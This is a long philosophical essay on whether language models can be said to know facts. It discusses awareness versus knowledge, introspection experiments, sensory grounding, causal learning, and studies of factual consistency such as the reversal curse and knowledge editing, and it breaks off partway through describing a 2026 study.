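Silva's outline of *Awareness and the Substructure of Knowledge* lists several ways in which being aware of a fact resembles knowing it. Nobody can be aware that the trains have stopped if they haven't. Being aware of a fact also requires the relevant concepts, so a baby can be aware of a cat without being aware that it is a cat. Nor can a person be aware of a fact by accident. If a man takes a pill that gives him random beliefs, and comes to believe that a clown has just stumbled into a tree near his home, he isn't aware of it even if it happened. But awareness doesn't require attention, since anyone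 who has learned that 2 + 2 = 4 is aware of it all day long. In his entry *Awareness*, Silva separates awareness from consciousness partly on these grounds, and notes that a person who falls asleep is still aware of what toasted halloumi tastes like.

Silva holds that whoever knows a fact is aware of it. It would be very odd to say, "She knows that he has arrived, but she isn't aware of it." But he thinks someone can be aware of a fact without knowing it. One of his examples is a careful reasoner who works out a proof correctly but won't believe the conclusion until she has checked it three times. Silva thinks she is aware that the conclusion is true before she believes it. In another example, people whom the logician Gödel has every reason to trust wrongly convince him that one of his proofs contains a mistake, yet he can't stop believing the result. Silva says Gödel no longer has enough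 reason to believe it but is still aware that it is true.

Silva's definitions separate the two as follows:

- Someone is aware of a fact if she represents it truly, and does so because she has used a reliable ability to form true representations.
- Someone knows a fact if she believes it for sufficient reasons, and could not easily have been wrong.

If this is right, Williamson was wrong to call knowing the most general mental state that requires truth. Poston's (2025) review of *Awareness and the Substructure of Knowledge* presents this as the book's central disagreement with Williamson. Silva was once closer to Williamson's view. His paper *Beliefless Knowing* (2019) treated awareness of a fact as the same thing as knowing it, which a note on the paper describes as a mistake.

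A sceptic about chatbots can draw on Silva to argue that if knowing a fact requires being aware of it, then a chatbot that isn't aware that Berlin is the capital doesn't know that it is. But the sceptic can't show that the chatbot lacks awareness by pointing out that it has no experiences, since awareness in this sense doesn't require any. Silva mentions sufficiently advanced language models, along with zombies, as beings that could arguably be aware of facts without being conscious. The sceptic would have to show that the model doesn't represent the fact, or doesn't do so through a reliable ability of its own. Both points are reasonable to argue about, but people already argue about them when they ask whether the model knows.

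Silva's distinction may also help us interpret the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who found that a classifier could pick out the right maker of the Volvo B58 from Gemma's internal states, even though Gemma never named it. This seemed too weak to count as knowledge because Gemma didn't seem to believe the answer, but on Silva's account a system might be aware of a fact without believing it. Whether Gemma was aware of the answer depends on whether the ability to tell it from the wrong ones belonged to Gemma or only to the classifier. Awareness also comes in degrees, as Gekhman and colleagues' measure does. A person can be vaguely or fully aware that prices are rising, but she can't vaguely know it.

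### Knowing without knowing that one knows

The chatbot may also be unaware that it knows something. This is a serious defect in a source of information, since people want to be told when an answer is a guess. It is less clear whether being unaware rules out knowledge, because the examples philosophers use most often support opposite conclusions.

BonJour's clairvoyant Norman gets a true belief from a reliable power that he has no idea he has. In a similar case that Keith Lehrer published in 1990, a surgeon secretly implants in a man's head a device that measures the temperature and makes him think of the right figure. Mr Truetemp, as Lehrer calls him, accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer says that he doesn't know it. Norman and Truetemp both lack any awareness that they know, and one might conclude that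 this disqualifies them from knowing.

Radford's examinee lacks it too. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010) retell his story with a student called Kate, and many people say that she knew the date. If they are right, and Lehrer and BonJour are right that the other two don't know, something else must separate the cases. The obvious candidate is that Kate once learned the date in the ordinary way and retained it, while Truetemp's thoughts come from a device that a stranger put in his head. Silva's definition of awareness excludes Truetemp for a related reason, that his true thoughts aren't due to an ability of his own.

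A pre-trained network is like the surgeon's device in that people built it. But it gives "1603" because it processed texts about Queen Elizabeth, which is a little like Kate's having read about her. Someone who thinks Kate knew the answer can't deny that the network knows it merely because the network isn't aware of where its answers come from.

Kate also raises the question of whether knowledge requires belief. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2011), by Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, presents her case and four others in which somebody plausibly knows something without clearly believing it. In one, a driver called Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but later absent-mindedly drives towards it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel surveyed people about the five cases, asking some whether the character knew the fact and others whether the character believed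 it. Respondents were more willing to attribute knowledge than belief. In a discussion of the paper, *knowing that p without believing that p*, Myers-Schulz explains the pattern with an idea from Ryle, who thought that "know" describes a capacity to get things right and "believe" only a tendency. Ben has the capacity, since he could tell anyone who asked that the bridge was closed, but for the moment he lacks the tendency.

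Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, reply that "believe" has two senses. Kate isn't thinking with any conviction that Elizabeth died in 1603, but the information is stored in her mind, which they call dispositional belief. When they worded their questions to bring out this sense, people's answers fitted the traditional view that whoever knows something believes it. But Dylan Murray, Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood ran four more studies for *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) and concluded that philosophers shouldn't take the link between knowledge and belief for granted.

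These surveys are evidence about how people use the words, and they don't show that knowledge without belief is possible. But they weaken one argument against saying that chatbots know things. If ordinary speakers don't require Kate to feel sure, or to be able to tell her knowledge from a guess, a critic can't use the ordinary meaning of "know" to require either of a machine. Rose and Schaffer's reply doesn't restore the argument, because on their view stored information that is available for use counts as belief, and a chatbot is more likely to have that than conviction. However, Kate is conscious whatever she feels about her answer, and some respondents may have taken that for granted.

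### Rules that speakers follow but can't state

In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers and linguists argued about a similar question, whether speakers know the principles of their own grammar. English speakers can tell that "Who did you go with?" is a possible question and "Who did you go and Mary?" isn't. The principles linguists propose to explain such judgements are often so technical that few speakers could follow them. Noam Chomsky said that speakers know these principles anyway. Critics answered that a person can't know a rule she has never heard of and couldn't understand.

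In 1969, Thomas Nagel proposed a test for whether a speaker knows a rule of grammar. He thought she could be said to know it if she could be brought to recognise it as an expression of her own understanding of the language. It wouldn't be enough for her to agree, after looking at enough sentences, that the rule describes how she talks. Nagel compared the rules of grammar with the unconscious beliefs that psychoanalysts attribute to their patients. A patient may come to recognise a long-held resentment of his brother as his own, instead of accepting it on the analyst's evidence.

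Some rules might pass this test, but many of the principles that linguists propose would surely fail it. In 1978 Stephen Stich gave another reason to deny that speakers believe these principles. Ordinary beliefs combine freely to support new inferences, whereas the information about grammar stored in the brain is isolated from them. Suppose a student believes that if a certain rule holds, then Chomsky is mistaken. Her brain may well use that rule whenever she speaks, but this won't lead her to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Stich called such states "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief.

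Smithies agrees that these states aren't beliefs, but rejects Stich's reason. He imagines a student whose stored rule does lead her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although she isn't at all disposed to judge that the rule holds. From her point of view, she has no apparent basis for the conclusion. Smithies says it would be irrational for her to draw it, so the stored rule can't be a belief, however well it connects with the rest of her mind. Someone who doesn't already think that belief depends on consciousness could reply that the student does believe the rule and is just bad at noticing what she believes.

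Chomsky came to see the argument as a dispute about a word. He offered to replace "know" with "cognize". Cognizing a rule is just like knowing it, except that the speaker may be unable to bring the rule to consciousness. He thought linguists could then get on with describing what speakers cognize. Paul's "instrumental knowledge" and Chalmers's "quasi-belief" serve much the same purpose for language models.

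But a chatbot's information about Berlin isn't much like a speaker's information about grammar. The chatbot can state that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and use this to plan a visit to the German parliament or correct a user who thinks the capital is Bonn. By Stich's standard, this information looks more like a belief than a subdoxastic state. The speaker's information about grammar is more like whatever the network uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, which has no obvious connection with what the chatbot writes when asked about verbs.

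Nagel's test is harder to apply to a chatbot. A person's recognition of a rule is good evidence that she follows it, because it comes from the same understanding that guides her. The chatbot in Broersen's example learned to state the rules of chess from one set of texts and to choose its moves from another. It may well say that it follows a certain rule if asked, but its answer would not be evidence of how it plays. To find out whether a model recognises what it has stored, researchers need a way to compare its reports about itself with what happens inside it.

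### What models can report about themselves

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models could predict their own success. They had a model answer a question, then showed it its answer and asked for the probability that the answer was true. With suitable wording, the larger models' probabilities were fairly close to how often they were right. The researchers also trained models to estimate, before giving any answer, how likely they were to know it. This worked well on questions like those in the training set but less well on unfamiliar kinds. The estimates also rose, appropriately, when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer.

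These models are old now, but the experiment shows what evidence of being aware that one knows might look like. Kate would have done badly at it, since she couldn't tell a date she had learned from a guess. However, Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that no current method of measuring a model's confidence is reliable. A model that states its confidence in words produces those words partly at random, and repeated sampling gives results that depend on settings the user can change. Reading confidence from the model's probabilities is a problem because they are probabilities of tokens, not of claims. Even so, if a model's estimates predict its errors on new questions, it must contain some information about what it can answer. The earlier dispute then recurs over whether this information amounts to awareness or is only a useful statistic.

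In *Do I Know This Entity?*, first released in 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues examined versions of Gemma and found patterns of internal activity that separated names the model could recall facts about, such as well-known athletes and films, from names it couldn't. When they switched these patterns on or off to make a familiar name look unfamiliar, the assistant tended to decline to answer questions about it. When they made an unknown name look familiar, the assistant tended to invent details. These patterns therefore help to produce the assistant's caution.

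This resembles the feeling of familiarity that people use to judge whether it's worth trying to remember something. It corresponds only roughly to awareness that one knows a fact, because a name can be familiar when the fact isn't. Many people who had read about Francesco Bartolomeo Conti once would recognise his name but have no idea where he was born. The result also doesn't show that the model feels anything, since a library catalogue can indicate whether the library has books on a subject without feeling anything.

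Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested something closer to introspection in 2025. He recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this activity to a model during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept only about a fifth of the time, even under the best conditions. In some of the successful trials, it reported the intrusion before writing anything related to the concept, so it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own text. Lindsey didn't claim that this ability showed experience.

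If models became better at detecting their own inclinations, they could come to know things the way blindsighted patients do. A patient reasons that he is inclined to guess "X", that his guesses are usually right, and that there is therefore probably an X. A model that noticed it was inclined to answer "Berlin", and had a record of its accuracy on capitals, could write out the same inference. Smithies would still object, because he thinks the patient knows his own inclination through conscious introspection, which a model without experience would lack.

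Some scientists think a system's organisation could settle whether it is conscious. On global workspace theory, which Schwitzgebel calls probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, information is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, such as those for speech, memory and planning. If researchers found that a language model shares information in this way, supporters of the theory would have a reason to think it conscious. Others would say the researchers had found only a very useful way of distributing information. The finding would be easier to connect with awareness of a fact than with consciousness, because a system can use widely available information for many purposes.

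Experience is hard to test for even in people. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* recounts how the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz gave blindsighted patients "commentary keys", which they pressed after each guess to report whether they had seen the stimulus. Phillips doubts that these reports show whether the patients saw it, because a patient may set too high a standard for saying yes. A language model's answers are even harder to interpret, because it learned what to say about experience from people who had it.

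## Whether knowing requires perception

A network trained only on text has never seen Berlin, and some people conclude that it can't know anything about the city. The idea that knowing depends on perceiving goes back at least to Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, from the fourth century BC, in which the young mathematician Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is perception.

Socrates raises several objections to the claim that knowledge is perception. Someone who hears a foreign language perceives the sounds but doesn't know what the speakers are saying. Someone who sees a thing and then shuts his eyes no longer perceives it, but he remembers it and surely still knows it. Finally, Socrates argues that we perceive colours through our eyes and sounds through our ears, but we don't perceive through either that a colour and a sound both exist, or that they are two things. We grasp these facts by thinking.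 Since nobody can reach a truth without grasping that something is the case, he concludes that knowledge lies in reasoning about what we perceive.

Perception could still be the source of all knowledge of the world, even though hardly anyone now defends Theaetetus's proposal that knowledge is perception. A lenient version of this claim requires such knowledge to trace back to someone's perception, while a strict version requires it to trace back to the knower's own. A network trained on text could meet the lenient requirement for knowledge of Berlin, for example, because people who had seen the city wrote about it, but it seems to fail the strict one.

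### Numbers, dates and colours

Mathematics is an exception to the claim that all knowledge rests on perception. Nobody finds out by looking that there is no largest prime number. Kant accepted that all our knowledge begins with experience, but denied that it all arises from experience. A child may need to handle blocks before she understands numbers, but the blocks aren't her evidence for what she later proves. A being that had never perceived anything might still be unable to think about numbers at all.

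Testimony is a harder problem for the strict version. Nobody alive saw Queen Elizabeth I die in 1603, but many people know that she did. A defender can reply that these people perceived the page where they read it. But a blind woman can learn the same date from a page in Braille, so it can't matter much which sense the reader uses. A language model receives the words as lists of numbers, and anyone who thinks this isn't good enough has to explain what touch provides that the numbers don't. If the answer is conscious experience, the objection is about awareness rather than perception.

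The lenient version also needs adjustment. A sensor on the track may record that a goods train passed at 3:10 in the morning, when nobody was there to perceive it. A clerk who reads the record at breakfast still knows that the train passed. The clerk's knowledge seems to depend on the train having caused the record.

Colour is a harder test of how much words can convey. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, which *Aligning sensations* quotes, John Locke describes a studious blind man who announced that he finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny told the National Eye Institute (2021) that people still tend to agree with Locke. They think a blind person could learn, as an arbitrary fact, that marigolds are yellow, but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

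*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. Participants were asked what colour various things usually are, how likely two things of the same kind are to share a colour, and why. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The two groups also made similar judgements about invented objects that nobody had described to them before. The blind participants therefore did worse on the arbitrary facts but about equally well on the reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of what Locke's followers expected.

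Barratt, reporting the study for the British Psychological Society, writes that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language. But language doesn't convey everything. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged that bears are larger than cows. Presumably no description fully conveys how scarlet looks, either. Knowing how scarlet looks is closer to what Russell called acquaintance than to knowledge of facts, and according to *Consensus Paper*, many blind people do know facts about how colours compare, such as that red is closer to orange than to green.

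These results show that people can know a good deal about colour without sight. They leave open whether people could know it without any senses, because the blind participants had held bananas and talked to other people all their lives.

### A thinker with no senses

Chalmers knows of no human being who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks that such a person would very probably never learn to think. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, therefore asks whether *any* possible being could think without ever having been able to sense. He calls such a being a pure thinker. Its best-known ancestor is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence in mid-air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, and would still affirm that he exists. The floating man has senses that he happens not to be using. Chalmers imagines an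 AI system that has none, and that thinks about arithmetic. He then argues as follows:

1. We can conceive of such a system.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible, unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. Nobody has found a convincing reason of this kind.

One possible reason to think that knowing requires perception is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. Chalmers replies that this is plausible for some concepts, such as *red*, but not for others, such as *two*. He likewise thinks the evidence supports the claim that some thinking involves the body, movement or the thinker's surroundings, but not that all thinking does.

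Chalmers's argument is a good one against anyone who says that a system without senses can't think at all. It helps less with knowledge, because he asks what a pure thinker could think and mostly leaves aside what it would be justified in believing. He also assumes that pure thinkers are conscious. Smithies, who holds that knowledge requires conscious experience, could agree that a conscious being might know arithmetic without senses and still deny that a network does.

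A pure thinker couldn't think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect its thoughts with him. Chalmers thinks language could supply the connection. If the thinker could receive and produce sentences, it could come to think about Obama as newspaper readers do, since Obama is one of the causes of what people write about him. Chalmers supports this with Hilary Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth, where rivers contain XYZ, a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical make-up. Two identical thinkers, one on each planet, could receive exactly the same texts. The one on Earth would be thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ, because a different liquid helped cause the texts on each planet.

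### A reader or a copy of the book

Millière and Buckner trace the opposing worry to Stevan Harnad, who pointed out in 1990 that nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, since each definition leads only to more words. In reply, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer to things in the way Saul Kripke thought names do. In Kripke's view, a speaker who knows almost nothing about a person can still refer to them by name, because a chain of earlier uses connects the name to that person.

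Kripke required each speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did, and it is doubtful that a language model intends anything. Steffen Koch answers that the design of language models ensures the same continuity in how names are used, because training makes them follow past usage. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and argues that even mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference.

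If Pepp is right, a model's sentences can be about Berlin, but this doesn't show that the model knows anything. A mechanically printed guide by a writer who went to Berlin is also about the city, but the guide knows nothing. The causal chain from the city through the writer reaches both the guide and its reader. Anyone who claims that the model knows things has to show that it is more like the reader than the guide.

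Suppose an old guidebook says that a museum closes at six and a newer one says five. A reader can compare the dates, trust the newer book, and work out that she must leave her hotel by three. The books can't do any of this, but a pre-trained network can do some of it, because it can combine information from several texts into a sentence that none of them contains. However, training on the old guidebook rewards the network for predicting "six". Training doesn't require it to decide which book to trust, though learning which sorts of text agree with each other may help it predict.

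Whether that disqualifies the network depends on what we require of people. David Hume thought we need evidence from our own experience that witnesses are usually reliable. Thomas Reid thought we may believe what others tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it. Hume's requirement is hard for the network to meet because it can only compare testimony with other testimony. Reid's is easier, but it assumes that the network can understand and believe what it receives. Chalmers also leaves this open, saying that what his imaginary thinker could know about other minds depends on how testimony works.

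An assistant with both guidebooks in its prompt can note their dates and plan the visit around the newer one. This is what the reader does, so a copy of the book is no longer a good comparison.

### What text leaves out

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,400 English words. The scales included how pleasant the word is, how strongly people experience the thing by smell, and how much they use their legs in dealing with it. Given the same instructions as people, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how human beings experience each thing.

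The table shows the number of scales with no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less closely than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Training input | Non-sensory scales | Sensory scales | Movement scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

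The two text-only models did not match people on any scale for the senses or movement. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision, and Xu and colleagues think its training on images was a major reason. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and its ratings for taste were about as human-like as another person's, even though pictures have no taste. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may close much of the gap.

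Low agreement on these scales doesn't mean that a model lacks the corresponding facts. A model could know that people smell roses and still misjudge whether they would rate the experience three or five. People also seem able to convey this information to a model without giving it their senses. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' judgements.

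*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct test of factual understanding. A model has to match a statement with the situation that makes it plausible. For instance, if a woman facing a clock turns left, the clock is now on her right, and if she turns right, it is on her left. The two situations use nearly the same words, so knowing which words tend to occur together helps little. The benchmark has 4,374 such items in 11 areas, and Ivanova and colleagues collected 12,480 human responses for comparison.

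All 20 models tested did worse than people. The models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. One would expect this pattern if some knowledge is hard to get without a body, but also if people write at length about things like deception and rarely mention where objects are in relation to them. The models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models today. Because the scores varied so much between areas, they are also a poor basis for saying that text-trained models know nothing about the world.

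### Learning about causes

Goddu and colleagues, who gave the example of the traffic light, hold that no amount of prediction could yield an understanding of causes. There is a sound statistical point behind this. When a barometer falls, a storm is more likely, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one on. If "do" marks something that we bring about ourselves, then:

P(storm | low reading) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm).

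Someone who only watched barometers and weather couldn't generally tell whether low readings cause storms or something else causes both. Judea Pearl concluded that systems that only fit patterns in data can't reason about actions or experiments.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested whether a system could learn to experiment just by imitating records of experiments. They built small artificial worlds in which five quantities, A to E, affected each other differently in each world. An expert program changed each quantity in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make one quantity as large as possible. A neural network learned only to predict the expert's actions. In its training data, changing D never affected E, even indirectly.

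The researchers then let the network act in worlds where D had the strongest influence on E. It discovered the new connection by experimenting and used it to get nearly the best possible results. Its choices were closer to the expert's strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. However, the network had to act for itself at this stage, because watching was not enough.

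They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game in which the player experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture matters. After four worked examples in which two of these had mattered, it could work out that the third mattered in a new game, but only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues reply to Pearl that text records interventions as well as passive observations. Scientific papers report experiments, and many people on the internet describe what they changed and what happened next. Most of us learned that smoking causes cancer in this way. The experiments Lampinen and colleagues ran used small, tidy worlds, and they expect active learning to work better. Still, their results are good evidence that learning to predict can support successful intervention. Goddu and colleagues could answer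 that the network still has no idea of one thing *making* another happen. They would then need to say what someone with that idea could do that the network couldn't, or accept that the difference doesn't show in behaviour.

### Cameras, searches and tools

Many of these objections concern a pre-trained network that has only received text. But suppose a traveller photographs the departure board and asks an assistant when the last train to Berlin leaves. The assistant answers "22:14", and if the board had listed 21:50, the photograph and the answer would have been different. The assistant gets the time from the photograph, not from someone's description of the board, so this looks like the direct causal contact that Yildirim and Paul require for worldly knowledge.

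Whether the assistant sees the board through its camera depends on what counts as a sense. Chalmers notes that a sense could be a channel for input, a picture-like way of representing things, or a kind of experience. Text already meets the first definition, image files may not meet the second because they are digital, and nobody knows whether the system has the experience required by the third. Images also made less difference to performance than one might expect. Versions of GPT-4 with and without them scored about the same on written exams such as law school tests. The camera doesn't change the fact that the assistant learned from text that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If text was too poor a source for that fact, the camera helps only if it improves the assistant's grasp of what cities are.

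A search mostly gives an assistant more testimony, but the testimony is recent and the assistant can compare sources. This answers much of Hume's worry and Shanahan's complaint that a bare network can't check anything. An assistant that runs a program, gets an error, changes one line and runs it again goes beyond testimony. It is doing an experiment, so Pearl's argument about passive data no longer applies to it.

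The assistant still has no body. This may matter for knowing how to ride a bicycle, or what it is like to carry a suitcase upstairs, but it is hard to see why it should matter for knowing when a train leaves. Engineers could in any case put the assistant in a robot. Goddu and colleagues' objection that models have no needs would still apply to the robot, because it isn't really about perception. Anyone who relies on this objection would have to say that a robot that had found its way around Berlin for years still didn't know where the station was.

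## Whether models hold facts firmly enough to count as knowing them

People who know a fact usually give the same answer however someone words the question, see at least the fact's obvious consequences, and act on it. Suppose a railway clerk tells one traveller that the last train to Berlin leaves at 22:14, and tells the next, who words the question slightly differently, that it leaves at 21:50. Her first answer was right, but most people would doubt that she knew it. They would also doubt it if she couldn't say whether someone arriving at 22:30 had missed the train, or if she needed the train herself and turned up at 23:00.

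Most views that don't require consciousness for knowledge do require a model to hold facts with some firmness. Cappelen and Dever start from correct answers to varied questions, and Paul starts from information that guides action. A model fails Nozick's fourth condition if a small change of wording changes its answer. An interpretivist can't explain a system's behaviour by a belief that its next answer contradicts. Smithies can ignore the matter, because he holds that a system without experiences knows nothing, however consistent it is.

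### The same question in other words

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. Two of the patterns were "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___". For every pair of patterns with the same meaning, they checked whether a model filled the gap with the same word. They measured consistency only for relations with a single right answer, since a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one sentence and Bulgaria in another hasn't contradicted itself. They also limited the models to answers of the right kind, which made the test easier.

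BERT-large, which had done best on the original cloze test, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of the pairs. How many facts it "knew" depends on how many wordings it must answer correctly. It gave the right answer to at least one wording for 65.7% of the facts, to the standard wording for 48.1%, and to every wording for only 29.5%.

Consistency alone does not show that a model knows something. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation was perfectly consistent but right 23.1% of the time. BERT-large was more consistent about facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than about facts it never got right (48.1%), so it may have held some facts more firmly than others, though the difference is modest.

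### The same fact in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a stranger failure. They invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 further on sentences about them, giving each fact in 30 wordings. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others the description, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

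| Order in training | Right when the question kept the order | Right when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The network hadn't learned the reverse even partially. When a prompt described Barrington's film, the network gave her name no higher probability than the name of another invented celebrity. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and adding other facts that appeared in both orders didn't help.

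The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, but when asked for the children of the parents it had named, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund and colleagues call this result tentative, since they didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and its developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. A film fan who read her name once in an article about Cruise might also fail to recognise it elsewhere. The failures with invented celebrities are harder to excuse, because a person who had studied thirty sentences about each of them would surely get some of the reversed questions right.

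The failure disappeared when the sentence was in the prompt. Given "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and asked who directed it, even the smallest version of GPT-3 almost always answered correctly. So the network could make the inference, but couldn't apply it to what it had learned from training on the sentence. Berglund and colleagues suggest this is because training rewards the network for predicting the end of a sentence from its beginning, which may change what it associates with Barrington without changing what it associates with the film.

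*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". Berlin is a city, but learning to answer "Berlin" whenever someone mentioned a city would make a network worse. The objection doesn't apply to the invented celebrities, because Berglund and colleagues meant each description to fit only one person.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem also persists after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are too rare to appear in both orders. Training the network on each text both forwards and backwards, while leaving names intact, helped a lot.

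Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside networks that had learned to reverse facts through other training methods. These methods worked only if they made the network predict the first name as well as the second. The researchers found little sign of a single representation for both directions, and their measurements better fitted two separate entries, one for each direction.

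It may not matter whether a network stores the two directions of a fact separately. A child who learns on different days that seven eights are 56 and that eight sevens are 56, as separate lines of a times table, knows both. But if the network needs a separate entry for each direction, it will presumably fail on the other direction wherever training supplied only one, so we can't infer from its answer to one question that it will answer the reverse correctly.

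### Changing one fact

Someone who learns that Prince had a brother can work out that the brother's siblings include Prince, and she won't change her mind about who Prince's mother was. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same holds for language models after a fact in their weights is changed. They tried three editing methods on models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA. They counted only edits that had worked, and only follow-up questions for which the model had already got the necessary facts right.

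Average accuracy on the follow-up questions ranged from 38% to 66%. Edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same person, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", but models did much worse on logical consequences. After edits with a method called ROME, the model GPT-J drew these correctly 53.8% of the time for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% of the time for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because so many other facts depend on them. Two years later, *ChainEdit* (2025) still described logical consequences as the most challenging part of the problem.

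Here too, putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. When the researchers left LLaMA's weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, its average accuracy was 29 points higher than with ROME. GPT-3, which they tested only this way, averaged between 78% and 90%. It still did badly on logical consequences, partly because it often declined to answer.

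These results are weaker evidence about ordinary knowledge than they look, because an edit is more like brain surgery than like learning. If a surgeon made the clerk say "21:50" by altering a few cells, we wouldn't expect her other beliefs about trains to change to match, and the resulting confusion wouldn't show that her beliefs had been disconnected before the operation. In a sample of the failures, the network usually gave neither the new answer nor the old one. It output that the answer was unknown, or something irrelevant. This suggests that the edits disturbed the related facts without correcting them, which could hardly happen if the facts had been completely separate.

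### Neurons for facts

The editing methods grew out of a theory about where a network stores facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Damai Dai and colleagues estimated how much each unit in a network contributed to the right answer in a fill-in-the-blank test. They claimed that a fact such as the capital of Canada depended mainly on a few units, which they called knowledge neurons. Setting these units to zero made the right answer less probable and had little effect on other words. If they were right, a fact would have a fairly specific location in the network after all. But they had tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences, and they left open whether a network could use what it stored for reasoning.

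Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They found one unit for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the second made plural words less likely, as expected, but it also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" can also go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", so the unit seems to respond to words that often occur with plurals and not to the rule itself. Switching off units overturned at most 5.2% of the network's choices about grammar. In tests by other researchers, it changed between 2% and 48% of answers about facts.

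ROME changes the target answer far more reliably, but Niu and colleagues found that the change didn't reliably carry over to reversed or reworded prompts. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it produced advice to see a lawyer about a toothache but a dentist about tooth pain. They also count it as a failure that the model with the Canada edit still identified Rome as the capital of Italy, which seems harsh, since the edit didn't specify that Rome was no longer Italy's capital.

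Niu and colleagues conclude that these parts of the network store patterns of word use and not knowledge. The evidence counts heavily against the idea that a fact is stored in a few units, but it is less relevant to whether the network knows the fact. Facts and grammar may well depend on the same machinery, but people also use one brain for both. And if a fact depends on many parts of a network at once, changing a few of them should produce patchy results like these. Niu and colleagues also write that the final decision lies with the rest of the model. Kenny would add that a neuron is not the kind of thing that can know anything, in a person or in a machine.

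### Newer models, and time to think

All these experiments used models that are now old. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without search or other tools. They wanted to know whether a wrong answer means that the model never stored the fact or that it can't get at it. They put each question to a model eight times and graded it as follows:

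g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

They then used two definitions:

- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that reproduce the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer comes.
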